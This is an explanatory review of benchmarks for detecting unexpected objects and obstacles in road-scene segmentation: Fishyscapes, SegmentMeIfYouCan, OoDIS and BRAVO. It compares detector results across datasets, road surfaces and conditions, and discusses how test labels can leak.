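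Since January 2020, FS Web has included a direct control for pasting artefacts. For each image, the software decides at random whether to paste an anomaly or an ordinary car, person, truck, bus, train or bicycle cut from the Cityscapes training images. A detector that merely detects pasting will also flag the ordinary objects, which lowers its precision. The control is imperfect because the software skips random placement and colour matching for the ordinary objects, so a detector could still tell the two groups apart by a strange position or by traces of the colour change.

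### The first results

Blum and colleagues applied detectors designed for image classifiers to DeepLabv3+, then among the best segmentation networks. They compared several families of detectors, including softmax scores and a version of the network with an extra class for void pixels.

*Bayesian DeepLab* switches off random units of the network, runs the same image several times and measures how much the runs disagree. For a pixel with class probabilities $p^1, \dots, p^T$ from T runs, the score is the mutual information

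$$I = H\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} p^t\right) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} H(p^t),$$

where H is the entropy. If two runs both give "road" and "car" 50% each, the score is 0, because the runs agree that the pixel is ambiguous. If one run is certain of "road" and the other of "car", the average is the same but the score is ln 2, or 0.69.

*Dirichlet DeepLab* predicts a distribution over possible class probabilities. Training makes this distribution narrow for known classes and flat for void pixels, which stand in for unknown classes.

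*Embedding density* methods estimate how common a pixel's internal features are among the Cityscapes training features. One version uses nearest neighbours. Another, which Blum and colleagues developed, trains an invertible network g to map each feature vector z to a point that follows a standard Gaussian distribution. The density of z is then

$$\log p(z) = \log \mathcal{N}(g(z); 0, I) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial z}\right|,$$

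where I here is the identity matrix, and a low value marks the pixel as anomalous. The "minimum" variant flags a pixel only if its density is low in every layer examined. The "weighted" variant combines the layers with weights fitted on validation images that contain anomalies.

The table gives selected results from the 2019 paper, in per cent. Segmentation accuracy is the mean intersection over union across the Cityscapes classes.

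| Method | Lost & Found AP | Lost & Found FPR95 | Static AP | Static FPR95 | Web March 2019 AP | Web June 2019 AP | Segmentation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.3 | 95.0 | 2.5 | 95.0 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 80.3 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 1.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 | 39.8 | 17.7 | 17.8 | 80.3 |
| Extra void class | 10.3 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 52.9 | 56.8 | 70.4 |
| Bayesian DeepLab | 9.8 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 15.5 | 52.1 | 54.7 | 73.8 |
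| Dirichlet DeepLab | 34.3 | 47.4 | 31.3 | 84.6 | 27.7 | 43.6 | 70.5 |
| Nearest-neighbour density | 3.5 | 30.0 | 44.0 | 20.2 | 50.4 | 36.5 | 80.3 |
| Learned density, minimum | 4.3 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 17.4 | 78.9 | 41.9 | 80.3 |
| Learned density, weighted | 4.7 | 24.4 | 57.2 | 13.4 | 73.2 | 40.4 | 80.3 |

The softmax baseline did poorly everywhere. On real hazards, its AP of 1.8% is not far above the 0.3% of random scores.

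The detectors ranked differently on pasted and real objects. Of the seven in the table, minimum density came first on the pasted objects of FS Static but fifth on the real objects of FS Lost & Found, while Dirichlet DeepLab went from sixth to first. A developer who relied on pasted objects alone would have chosen a method that did badly on real ones. Dirichlet DeepLab's first place is itself doubtful, because it had the best AP on FS Lost & Found but also the highest FPR95.

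AP fell on the real images for every method except Dirichlet DeepLab, partly because anomalies cover a much smaller share of the pixels there. The network with a void class had nearly the same FPR95 on both datasets (19.4% and 22.1%), yet its AP fell from 45.0% to 10.3%. Rarity cannot explain why the minimum-density method's FPR95 rose from 17.4% to 47.2%. Blum and colleagues point to the unfamiliar scenery in the Lost & Found images, which show residential streets, industrial areas and large car parks. They found that detectors often flagged ordinary parts of these scenes.

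Results on FS Web showed that blending can distort a score. Between March and June 2019, the minimum-density AP fell from 78.9% to 41.9%, while the void-class network and Bayesian DeepLab improved slightly. Both the objects and the blending had changed, but harder objects would probably have hurt those two methods too. Blum and colleagues concluded that the density methods had been detecting traces of the March blending. The cars and people pasted into images in January 2020 did not affect the density methods, which Blum and colleagues took as a sign that the June improvements had removed the problem.

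Methods that improved detection often reduced segmentation accuracy. Adding a void class lowered it by 9.9 percentage points, and Dirichlet training lowered it by 9.8. Bayesian DeepLab lost 6.5 points, but it used a smaller network than the others, so the random switching may not account for the whole loss. The density methods use an unchanged network, so they did not reduce accuracy.

Softmax did better at a related task in the paper's appendix, finding pixels that the network had mislabelled in foggy, unusual or foreign street scenes. Its AP was 67.4%, against 38.9% for random scores. Bayesian DeepLab reached 73.8% with the entropy of its averaged predictions, but its network also made more mistakes, which itself raises AP. A network's confidence can therefore be useful for detecting its errors on familiar classes but still fail to detect unfamiliar objects, such as a sheep on the road.

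### Training on anomalies pulls ahead

In 2019 Blum and colleagues found that methods trained on OOD data were about as good as the others on most of the datasets. They reversed this finding in their 2021 article, after other groups had submitted programs. The best method on every dataset now used OOD data in training and was at least 38% better than any method that did not.

One of the new submissions, the *outlier head*, adds a second output to the segmentation network and trains it on both ID and OOD examples. Another, *SynBoost*, combines the network's own uncertainty with image resynthesis. Three of SynBoost's four authors, Blum, Siegwart and Cadena, are also organisers of the benchmark. In Wizwand's *Anomaly Segmentation on Fishyscapes Web Oct. 2020 v1 (test)*, a third-party table, the outlier head has an AP of 64.0% on the October 2020 objects and an entry that is probably SynBoost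 has 61.3%, compared with 35.8% for Bayesian DeepLab and 29.2% for embedding density.

The outlier head succeeded on objects that appeared online after its submission, which suggests that it had not just learned to recognise the particular anomalies in its training data. A network can apparently learn something about unknown objects from examples of others. This does not hold for every method trained on such data. Dirichlet DeepLab's scores varied so much between versions of FS Web that Blum and colleagues suspected it of overfitting to certain kinds of object.

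The 2021 article also timed each method on 500 Cityscapes images, using the same type of graphics card. Methods that needed further processing after the network's forward pass could take a hundred times as long as single-pass methods, which is a serious handicap in a moving car.

### The leaderboard and the end of the updates

The organisers updated FS Web less often than they had planned. Their 2021 article plots results for five versions, from March, June and September 2019 and January and October 2020. The gap between versions grew from three months to nine, and the article says only that new objects are collected regularly. The updates appear to have stopped in 2020. Wizwand's table still refers to the October 2020 version, and later papers generally report only on FS Static and FS Lost & Found.

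If so, the benchmark has lost its strongest protection for newer methods. Under the organisers' rule, they cannot score a program submitted after October 2020 on any version of FS Web. They have had to test the leading methods since then on two fixed datasets whose sources are public.

Another third-party table, OpenCodePapers' *anomaly-detection-on-fishyscapes-l-f*, shows how far scores on real hazards had risen by late 2022. It may be less up to date than the official ranking on the Fishyscapes website.

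| Method | Date | AP | FPR95 | Approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDNP+OE | November 2022 | 69.8% | 7.5% | Nearest neighbours in feature space, with outlier exposure |
| NFlowJS-GF | December 2021 | 69.4% | 2.0% | Training on synthetic anomalies, plus extra normal road scenes |
| cDNP | November 2022 | 62.2% | 8.9% | Nearest neighbours in feature space |
| RPL+CoroCL | November 2022 | 54.0% | 2.3% | Residual pattern learning |

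Nearest-neighbour density had an AP of only 3.5% in 2019, so the same basic idea gained almost 59 points in three years. The table compares complete systems, so it cannot show how much of this gain came from the detection score. Fishyscapes doesn't prescribe a base model or a fixed set of training images, and NFlowJS-GF, for instance, was trained on two additional road datasets, Vistas and WildDash 2.

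More recent papers report higher scores, but not necessarily on the hidden images. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports an AP of 95.3% on FS Static and 93.1% on FS Lost & Found. The second figure is 23 points above the best score in OpenCodePapers' table, which suggests it comes from the 100 public validation images. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 75.0% on FS Lost & Found, the highest among the methods it compares, but reaches this figure only with prompts for OOD objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) labels its Fishyscapes results as validation results.

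Blum and colleagues reported that the validation and test sets mostly ranked methods in the same order, but that the absolute scores could differ widely. On FS Static, for example, one version of their learned-density detector had an AP of 36.0% on the 30 validation images and 52.5% on the 1,000 test images.

The 2026 vision-language paper seems to compare its own method's scores on the public images with a baseline's scores on the hidden ones. Its table of validation results lists the softmax baseline with an FPR95 of 39.8% and an AP of 12.9% on FS Static, and an FPR95 of 44.8% on FS Lost & Found. All three numbers are identical to the benchmark results that Blum and colleagues published in 2019. The AP on FS Lost & Found differs slightly, at 1.3% instead of 1.8%.

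OoDIS, a newer benchmark, adds labels for individual objects to the real-object images in FS Lost & Found and to SegmentMeIfYouCan. *SAFe* (2026) uses OoDIS to test whether a detector can separate one unknown object from another.

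## SegmentMeIfYouCan: real road scenes ranked by objects found

Research groups at the University of Wuppertal, EPFL and ETH Zürich released SegmentMeIfYouCan in 2021. Two of its nine authors, Hermann Blum and Roland Siegwart, had helped organise Fishyscapes. Unlike Fishyscapes, the new benchmark uses only photographs of real scenes.

### Shortcomings of the earlier data

Chan and colleagues compared their two datasets with other real road data that researchers were using.

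| Dataset | Images | Scenes | Object types | Location | Test labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found, test set | 1,203 | 13 | 9 | Germany | Public |
| LiDAR guided Small Obstacle, test set | 491 | 2 | 6 | India | Public |
| CAOS BDD-Anomaly, test set | 810 | 810 | 3 | United States | Public |
| RoadAnomaly21 | 100 | 100 | 26 | Worldwide | Private |
| RoadObstacle21 | 327 | 8 | 31 | Germany, Switzerland | Private |

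Lost and Found, the source of Fishyscapes' real images, has many images but few scenes because it takes many frames from each video. One sequence supplies 18 nearly identical images. A detector that misses a small box in one of them will probably miss it in the other 17, so together they amount to little more than one test. RoadObstacle21 includes at most six frames from any sequence, and the distance to the obstacle changes noticeably between them.

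Some of the older labels were also inconsistent. Lost and Found counts children as anomalies but not other people, although Cityscapes has a class for people, so a network that correctly recognises a child as a person is scored as missing an anomaly. BDD-Anomaly counts motorcycles, bicycles and trains as anomalies, but all three appear in Cityscapes, so it is unsuitable for networks trained on Cityscapes, which most of these detectors use. Chan and colleagues also found mislabelled bicycles and trains in BDD-Anomaly.

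Fishyscapes and CAOS both added synthetic images to make up for their few types of real object. Chan and colleagues argue that such images don't represent what happens on real roads. Like Blum and colleagues, they object to public test labels. They found no trustworthy public ranking other than Fishyscapes.

RoadObstacle21 has more than three times as many object types as Lost and Found but fewer scenes (8 compared with 13). Its scenes do include gravel, brick, cracked and wet roads. RoadAnomaly21 has a different scene in every image, but only 100 images.

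### The anomaly track and the obstacle track

The benchmark has two tracks with separate rankings. The anomaly track uses RoadAnomaly21, a set of 100 openly licensed photographs from the web. Anomalies can appear anywhere in the picture, and nobody placed them there for the benchmark. In 59 images the anomalies are only animals, in 23 only vehicles such as rickshaws, carriages and jet skis, in 7 both, and in 11 other things such as tents or cones.

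The obstacle track uses the RoadObstacle21 dataset. The organisers put objects such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps on roads and photographed them from various distances. The benchmark uses 222 of these images and 105 from an earlier paper on road inpainting, a method that redraws patches of road. The obstacles range from 18 to 77,435 pixels. Another 85 images, taken at night or in snowstorms, don't count toward the main ranking.

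Chan and colleagues created the obstacle track because it can be unclear whether an object belongs to a known class. Cityscapes has a class for cars, but people could disagree about whether it includes vans or rickshaws. Cityscapes also has "void" regions, which contain objects that have no class but still appear in the network's training images. Deciding whether something is standing on the road is much easier, and a self-driving car needs this information.

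The obstacle track in principle covers both known and unknown objects, but the organisers chose only obstacles that also count as anomalies, so that anomaly detectors could enter without changes. The track therefore does not test whether a detector would miss a fallen bicycle or a person lying on the road.

### Labelling rules and void pixels

The annotators used three labels in both datasets, with different meanings.

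| Label | RoadAnomaly21 | RoadObstacle21 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Anything that fits one of the 19 Cityscapes classes | Drivable road, including patches that look unusual |
| Anomaly or obstacle | Objects of interest that clearly fit none of the classes | Any object surrounded by drivable road |
| Void (not scored) | Mountains, water, street lights, ambiguous cases | Everything outside the road |

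*Segment Me If You Can*, a set of slides about the benchmark by Chan, Lis and colleagues, illustrates the labeling rules with a horse-drawn carriage. The carriage and its horses are labeled as anomalies. The parasols and a chair in the background are also unknown objects, but they are labeled void, as are the gaps in the carriage that show the background. At least three people reviewed the labels of each image.

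Void pixels don't affect a detector's score. They make up about 4% of RoadAnomaly21 and 61% of RoadObstacle21. Houses and trees are void on the obstacle track, so a detector can flag them all without penalty, but on the anomaly track they would count as false alarms. An obstacle detector used in a car would need another program to find the road first, which the benchmark doesn't test.

### Public images, private labels

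Participants download the test images, run their detector and upload an anomaly score for every pixel. The organisers compare the scores with their private labels. According to *Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025), submitting to the leaderboard is the only way to get results on the 100 anomaly images. Participants may use any network and any training data. Chan and colleagues recommend a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes, and they allow auxiliary OOD images, including images that help a detector cope with unfamiliar scenery. Their results tables mark the methods that use OOD data.

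This is simpler than submitting a program to Fishyscapes, but it offers less protection. Participants can look at the test images and adjust their detector until the results look right, and they could label the 100 anomaly images by hand. Unlike Fishyscapes' organisers, SegmentMeIfYouCan's cannot run an old entry on new images. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers may overfit to the benchmark even though the labels are private.

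Some of the labels are not entirely private either. RoadAnomaly21 extends the older RoadAnomaly dataset, whose 60 images have public labels. Chan and colleagues added 68 new images to reach 100, so the other 32 apparently come from the older set. The new labels are finer, but anyone who tunes a detector on RoadAnomaly is probably tuning it on about a third of the test images. *SAFe*, for example, uses RoadAnomaly as one of three datasets for comparing design choices.

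Results on the public validation images are a poor substitute for test results. Road inpainting has an AP of 90.4% on the 30 obstacle validation images but 52.6% on the test images. Image resynthesis has 76.4% on the ten anomaly validation images and 52.3% on the test images.

### The launch results

Chan and colleagues filled the first leaderboard themselves, with ten methods on the anomaly track and eleven on the obstacle track. The table gives the results in per cent. F1 is the component score averaged over eleven overlap thresholds.

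| Method | Uses OOD data | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Anomaly F1 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 | Obstacle F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | No | 28.0 | 72.0 | 5.9 | 15.7 | 16.6 | 6.9 |
| ODIN | No | 33.1 | 71.7 | 6.0 | 21.2 | 15.4 | 10.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | No | 20.0 | 87.0 | 2.9 | 20.9 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | No | 28.9 | 69.5 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 50.6 | 1.0 |
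| Ensemble | No | 17.7 | 91.1 | 3.4 | 1.1 | 77.2 | 1.3 |
| Void classifier | Yes | 36.8 | 63.5 | 7.6 | 9.2 | 41.5 | 5.9 |
| Learned embedding density | No | 37.5 | 70.8 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 46.4 | 2.4 |
| Image resynthesis | No | 52.3 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 37.2 | 4.7 | 9.5 |
| Road inpainting | No | – | – | – | 52.6 | 47.1 | 40.2 |
| SynBoost | Yes | 56.4 | 61.9 | 11.5 | 70.3 | 3.1 | 40.4 |
| Maximised entropy | Yes | 85.5 | 15.0 | 34.5 | 85.1 | 0.8 | 54.2 |

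Random scores would get an AP of about 14% on the anomaly track, so the ensemble and the Mahalanobis distance did little better than chance there. On the obstacle track, random scores would get 0.3%.

*Maximised entropy*, the winner on both tracks, is a form of outlier exposure. Its developers start from a network trained on Cityscapes and briefly retrain it on a mixture of Cityscapes and outlier images. The outliers come from COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and show none of the Cityscapes classes. The retraining minimises

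$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(x)\right],$$

where y is the correct class of a Cityscapes pixel, K is the number of classes and λ sets the weight of the outliers. The Cityscapes term rewards correct labels. The outlier term is smallest when all K classes have the same probability.

The detection score is the entropy of the probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$. With 19 classes, it ranges from 0 for complete certainty to 2.94 for an even split. A pixel with a 97% probability of being road and the remaining 3% spread evenly over the other 18 classes scores about 0.22.

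Most of maximised entropy's improvement over maximum softmax seems to come from retraining with outliers. Maximum softmax, ODIN, the Mahalanobis distance and maximised entropy all used the same network architecture, and retraining lowered its segmentation accuracy on Cityscapes only from 90.3% to 89.3%. Yet AP rose from 28.0% for maximum softmax to 85.5% for maximised entropy on the anomaly track, and from 15.7% to 85.1% on the obstacle track. Comparisons with the other methods are less controlled because their networks were less accurate. Monte Carlo dropout, the void classifier and embedding density used a network with 80.3% accuracy, and image resynthesis used one with 79.9%.

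Organisers of the benchmark had co-authored the top three methods on each track. Chan and Rottmann worked on maximised entropy, Blum and Siegwart on SynBoost, and Lis on image resynthesis and road inpainting. The organisers scored every method the same way, but these co-authors had also helped choose the data, so results from outside groups were an important check.

The object scores were much lower than the pixel scores. On the obstacle track, maximised entropy found 252 of 388 obstacles at the most lenient overlap threshold and produced 151 false objects, roughly one for every two images. The methods did worst on small objects and missed many of them completely.

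Vehicles were harder to detect than animals. Maximised entropy had an average F1 of 41.9% on images whose only anomalies were animals, and 16.2% on those with only anomalous vehicles. The overall F1 in this breakdown by anomaly type is 28.7%, not 34.5%, so its figures are comparable only with one another. A rickshaw may be harder than a cow to recognise as new because it has wheels and windows and appears on the road, like the cars in Cityscapes.

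### Why detectors built for classifiers did badly

Maximum softmax, ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance come from image classification. On road scenes, their scores are used to rank millions of pixels from different roads together. At the most lenient overlap threshold, maximum softmax missed 204 of the 262 anomalies in RoadAnomaly21 and produced 681 false detections.

Chan and colleagues attribute much of the failure to covariate shift. The Mahalanobis distance and embedding density measure how far a pixel's features lie from those of Cityscapes, which shows German streets in clear weather. Gravel and wet asphalt also lie far from Cityscapes, even though they are normal road surfaces. Embedding density found 243 of the 388 obstacles, more than most methods, but it also produced 10,972 false objects, or about 34 per image.

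The AP on each type of road shows how strongly the surface affects a detector.

| Road in RoadObstacle21 | Images | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis distance | Road inpainting | Maximised entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey asphalt, village and forest | 66 | 43.4 | 84.7 | 93.5 | 94.8 |
| Bricks | 39 | 32.7 | 83.6 | 93.5 | 93.9 |
| Gravel | 33 | 39.5 | 65.8 | 88.4 | 98.6 |
| Motorway | 30 | 4.8 | 61.2 | 83.1 | 64.3 |
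| Dark asphalt after rain, with leaves | 47 | 69.3 | 46.7 | 77.0 | 96.9 |
| Cracked road, surrounded by snow | 40 | 11.7 | 25.9 | 21.0 | 77.1 |
| Wet road reflecting the sun | 72 | 2.1 | 13.9 | 29.4 | 43.2 |
| All images | 327 | 15.7 | 20.9 | 52.6 | 85.1 |

The Mahalanobis distance does well on grey asphalt and bricks, but its AP on all images together is lower than on six of the seven surfaces, probably because its scores shift from one surface to another. AP ranks the pixels of all images together, so if plain wet road gets higher scores than a tree stump on grey asphalt, AP falls even when the detector ranks pixels correctly within each scene. A car using a fixed threshold would have the same problem.

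Outlier exposure reduced the problem but didn't remove it. Maximised entropy's AP fell by about half on the wet road, and road inpainting beat it on the motorway. Cracks and reflections also caused false detections in road inpainting, which flags whatever differs from the road it has redrawn.

### Scores since 2021

By 2026, several groups had raised pixel-level AP above 90% on both tracks. *SAFe* (September 2026) compares ten methods on AP and FPR95. The table shows a selection, plus maximised entropy for comparison. Years are publication years and may differ from leaderboard entry dates.

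| Method | Year | Approach | Anomaly AP | Anomaly FPR95 | Obstacle AP | Obstacle FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximised entropy | 2021 | Retraining on outliers | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| EAM | 2023 | Mask-based network | 93.8 | 4.1 | 92.9 | 0.5 |
| RbA | 2023 | Mask-based network | 94.5 | 4.6 | 95.1 | 0.1 |
| UNO | 2024 | Mask-based network | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| PixOOD | 2024 | Large pretrained image model | 68.9 | 54.3 | 88.9 | 0.3 |
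| FlowCLAS | 2026 | Large pretrained image model, outliers | 94.3 | 6.6 | 94.2 | 0.1 |
| SAFe | 2026 | Two large pretrained image models, segmenter | 95.9 | 4.1 | 95.5 | 0.04 |

UNO has the highest AP on the anomaly track, and SAFe has the highest on the obstacle track. Nine of the ten methods that *SAFe* compares score between 92.9% and 96.3% on the anomaly track. That track has only 100 test images, so a difference of one point could depend on a few large objects.

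EAM, RbA and UNO build on Mask2Former, a network that predicts whole regions and classifies each one, instead of classifying every pixel separately. The pixels of an object therefore tend to get similar scores, which avoids the speckled results of older detectors. RbA treats a region as unknown if it fits none of the known classes.

PixOOD, FlowCLAS and SAFe use features from DINOv2 or DINOv3, large vision models trained on images without labels. These features are not enough on their own, since PixOOD has an FPR95 of 54.3% on the anomaly track. FlowCLAS also trains with auxiliary outliers, but SAFe does not, so outlier exposure, which decided the ranking in 2021, is no longer necessary for a top score.

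SAFe instead models how common each feature is for each Cityscapes class, much as embedding density did for Cityscapes features in general. It then averages the scores within regions outlined by SAM3, a segmentation model that accepts text prompts. SAM3 also finds everything that matches "road" and four other background classes, and SAFe gives those pixels the lowest score in the image. This addresses the false alarms on unusual road surfaces. However, SAFe is slow. It takes 7.7 seconds per image, about three quarters of which is spent running SAM3, while maximised entropy needed about one second on an older graphics card.

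### Gains in pixels and gains in objects

Component scores have also improved but remain much lower. *SAFe*'s comparison omits them, and other papers report them for fewer methods. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (March 2026) reports an average F1 of 48.7% on the anomaly track and 70.1% on the obstacle track, the best among the methods it compares.

| Track | Metric | Best at launch | Best in the 2026 comparisons | Share of the gap to 100% closed |
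|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | AP | 85.5 | 96.3 | 74% |
| Anomaly | F1 | 34.5 | 48.7 | 22% |
| Obstacle | AP | 85.1 | 95.5 | 70% |
| Obstacle | F1 | 54.2 | 70.1 | 35% |

F1 rose more than AP in percentage points. But AP is now close to its maximum, while detectors still miss or badly outline many objects and report false ones. The F1 figures may understate the progress, because a method outside that comparison could have scored higher.

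*Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents SOTA, a method that fine-tunes an earlier version of SAM to refine the scores of existing detectors. On the anomaly track, SOTA's average F1 was 14.7 points higher than RbA's. The average share of each predicted region that lay on a true anomaly rose by 18.3 points, while the average overlap with true objects rose by only 5.6, so most of the gain came from predicting fewer false regions. The paper reports a higher F1 than SOTA's on the anomaly track for another method, ContMAV, which has no results on the obstacle track.

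SOTA's developers report that their method clearly beats RbA at the pixel level, but in *SAFe*'s table RbA has the higher AP on both tracks (94.5% against 93.9%, and 95.1% against 91.9%). The two papers may have used different versions of RbA, so the F1 gain may not apply to the version in *SAFe*'s table.

A method with a very low false positive rate can still detect false objects. On the obstacle track, the best FPR95 fell from 0.8% to 0.04%, or from 8,000 to 400 wrongly flagged pixels per million pixels of clear road. Those 400 pixels could form eight false obstacles of 50 pixels each, the smallest size that the benchmark's default procedure keeps.

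Under SegmentMeIfYouCan's F1 score, one predicted region can count for several objects that stand close together. RWTH Aachen's *OoDIS* (2024) counts each object separately. Under this stricter test, SAFe has an object-level AP of 41.7% on RoadObstacle21, compared with a pixel-level AP of 95.5% on the same images. The object-level AP rises to 66.7% if a predicted mask needs an IoU of only 50% with the true object.

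## Whether road-anomaly gains hold on other roads and sensors

The best detector on one road benchmark is not necessarily the best on another. Chan and colleagues tested this in 2021 by running the same detectors on four datasets. Two were their own tracks, and two came from the older Lost and Found dataset: the Fishyscapes validation images, and Lost and Found's own test set without the images of children and bicycles. The table gives AP in per cent.

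| Method | RoadAnomaly21 | Fishyscapes Lost & Found (validation) | RoadObstacle21 | Lost and Found (test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 14.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Maximum softmax | 28.0 | 5.6 | 15.7 | 30.1 |
| ODIN | 33.1 | 15.5 | 21.2 | 51.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 20.0 | 32.9 | 20.9 | 55.0 |
| Learned embedding density | 37.5 | 8.9 | 0.8 | 61.7 |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3 | 5.1 | 37.2 | 57.1 |
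| Road inpainting | – | – | 52.6 | 83.0 |
| SynBoost | 56.4 | 64.9 | 70.3 | 81.8 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5 | 44.3 | 85.1 | 77.9 |

Maximised entropy beat SynBoost by 29 points on RoadAnomaly21 but lost to it by 21 points on the Fishyscapes images. Still, the two methods ranked first and second on three of the four datasets, and on the fourth, only road inpainting beat them.

The order changed much more among the lower-ranked methods. Embedding density came last of eleven methods on RoadObstacle21 but fourth on the Lost and Found test set. The Mahalanobis distance came ninth of ten on RoadAnomaly21 but third on the Fishyscapes images. Over all ten methods, the rank correlation between RoadAnomaly21 and the Fishyscapes images is only 0.44, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation between the two obstacle datasets is 0.67.

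Chan and colleagues attribute the better results of the classifier-based methods on the two Lost and Found sets to scenery that closely resembles Cityscapes.

The ranking of methods can even change within Fishyscapes. In *OoDDINO*'s comparison, maximised entropy scores higher than SynBoost on the pasted objects of FS Static (72.9% against 66.4%) but lower on the real objects of FS Lost & Found (41.3% against 60.6%).

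### Object size, scored area and road surface

The average anomaly covers 4.1% of the image in RoadAnomaly21 and 0.13% in the Fishyscapes validation set, and detectors generally do worse on small objects.

But size alone does not explain why SynBoost won on the Fishyscapes images. The obstacles in RoadObstacle21 are slightly smaller, averaging 0.10% of the image, yet maximised entropy won there by 15 points.

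The scored area probably matters more. The Lost and Found test set scores only the road, whereas the Fishyscapes labels also cover buildings and the rest of the scene. AP fell from 77.9% on Lost and Found to 44.3% on Fishyscapes for maximised entropy, from 81.8% to 64.9% for SynBoost and from 57.1% to 5.1% for image resynthesis. Anomalous pixels are also rarer in the Fishyscapes set, which lowers AP by itself, and the two sets contain different images. Even so, the unequal drops suggest that some methods raise many more false alarms away from the road.

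Of the two leading methods, maximised entropy had a higher AP than SynBoost on all seven daytime surfaces in RoadObstacle21, but the size of its lead depended on the surface. It led by 31 points on the cracked road (77.1% against 46.1%) and by 0.1 points on the wet road reflecting the sun. SynBoost had the higher average F1 for detecting objects on the motorway (48.8% against 35.1%) and on bricks (70.3% against 61.0%).

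### Night, snow and Indian roads

The main obstacle ranking leaves out the 85 night and snowstorm images because they differ so much from Cityscapes, but Chan and colleagues published scores for them in an appendix. The table compares AP on these images with AP on the 327 images in the main ranking.

| Method | Main ranking | Night | Snowstorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 15.7 | 6.0 | 1.6 |
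| Image resynthesis | 37.2 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| Road inpainting | 52.6 | 51.2 | 55.3 |
| SynBoost | 70.3 | 14.5 | 46.4 |
| Maximised entropy | 85.1 | 41.0 | 30.5 |

Maximised entropy lost more than half its AP both at night and in snow, and road inpainting took first place. Road inpainting redraws each patch of road from its surroundings, so darkness or snow that affects the whole road may matter less to it. Its average F1 was still only 28.0% at night and 35.0% in snow. The samples are small, but drivers would most want help in these conditions.

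Later results for these images alone are hard to find. RWTH Aachen's OoDIS benchmark uses 412 test images from RoadObstacle21. That is 327 plus 85, so they probably include the night and snow scenes, but the benchmark has no separate score for them.

The launch methods did worse still on an Indian dataset, LiDAR guided Small Obstacle Segmentation. SynBoost had the best AP, 12.5%, and missed more than four in five obstacles even at the most lenient overlap threshold. Maximised entropy had an AP of 4.9%. Chan and colleagues consider the dataset unsuitable for camera-only methods because its images are deliberately difficult, with poor light, blur and barely visible obstacles.

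Newer methods have also struggled on Indian roads. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) trained detectors on German street videos and ran them on LidarSOD, which appears to be the same Indian dataset. RbA, which has a pixel-level AP above 94% on both SegmentMeIfYouCan tracks, produced many false obstacles. So did Mask2Anomaly, another mask-based method, and the paper's own CC-SAM2. The problem was worse on night images. This finding comes from inspecting the predicted maps, so it doesn't show how much each method's performance dropped.

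Researchers also disagree about what a detector should do on an unfamiliar road. *Generalize or Detect?* (2024) argues that a network should label known classes correctly in new conditions and flag only new objects. Its tests include 200 images of bad weather and night scenes with objects added by a generative model, and 240 fully synthetic images.

*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) instead builds a monitor from Cityscapes images and tests it on both Indian streets and SegmentMeIfYouCan scenes. The monitor is supposed to flag a change of country, so an alarm on an ordinary Indian street would be correct in this test and an error in the other.

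### BRAVO: several shifts in one score

The BRAVO Challenge of 2024 combined the two demands. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, describe nearly 100 submissions. Entrants in the main track could train only on Cityscapes. The organisers then tested their networks on six sets of images:

- real scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness, from a dataset called ACDC
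- the SegmentMeIfYouCan scenes
- 500 Cityscapes images with synthetic raindrops on the lens
- 308 with synthetic light flares
- 329 with random backgrounds in place of the original ones
- 656 with generated objects from 26 unknown classes

Each network had to supply a class and a confidence value for every pixel. A *semantic* score S combines the accuracy of the classes with measures of whether confidence was high where the class was right and low where it was wrong. An *OOD* score O is the harmonic mean of AUROC, AP and 1 − FPR95 for detecting unknown objects from low confidence. The ranking uses the harmonic mean of the two,

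$$\text{BRAVO index} = \frac{2SO}{S+O},$$

which stays low if either part is low.

| Entry | Index | Semantic | OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 with a linear output layer (winner) | 77.9 | 69.8 | 88.1 |
| DINOv2 with Mask2Former (same team) | 64.5 | 49.7 | 92.1 |
| PixOOD, best version | 61.2 | 58.7 | 64.0 |
| SegFormer (organisers' baseline) | 47.1 | 45.3 | 49.2 |
| RbA (organisers' baseline) | 37.7 | 27.7 | 59.2 |

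RbA did not keep its high position in the challenge. It detected unknown objects better than the other baselines in the main track, but its confidence values were a poor guide to whether it had labelled known classes correctly. PixOOD, which is far behind RbA on SegmentMeIfYouCan's anomaly track, did better than RbA on both tasks. The comparison may be a little unfair to RbA, because it was a baseline run by the organisers, not an entry tuned for the challenge.

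The winners used the maximum softmax probability as their detector, one of the weakest methods on the 2021 leaderboard, but changed the network. They attached a single linear layer to the pretrained model DINOv2 and fine-tuned the whole model on Cityscapes. With network size, output layer and detector held the same, DINOv2 had an OOD score of 70.6, against 47.6 for a network pretrained on ImageNet.

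This result may mean that DINOv2's features are more reliable under unfamiliar conditions. But its pretraining images probably also included many animals and household objects, so a cow on the road may fall outside the Cityscapes classes yet still resemble images the network was trained on. BRAVO's test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

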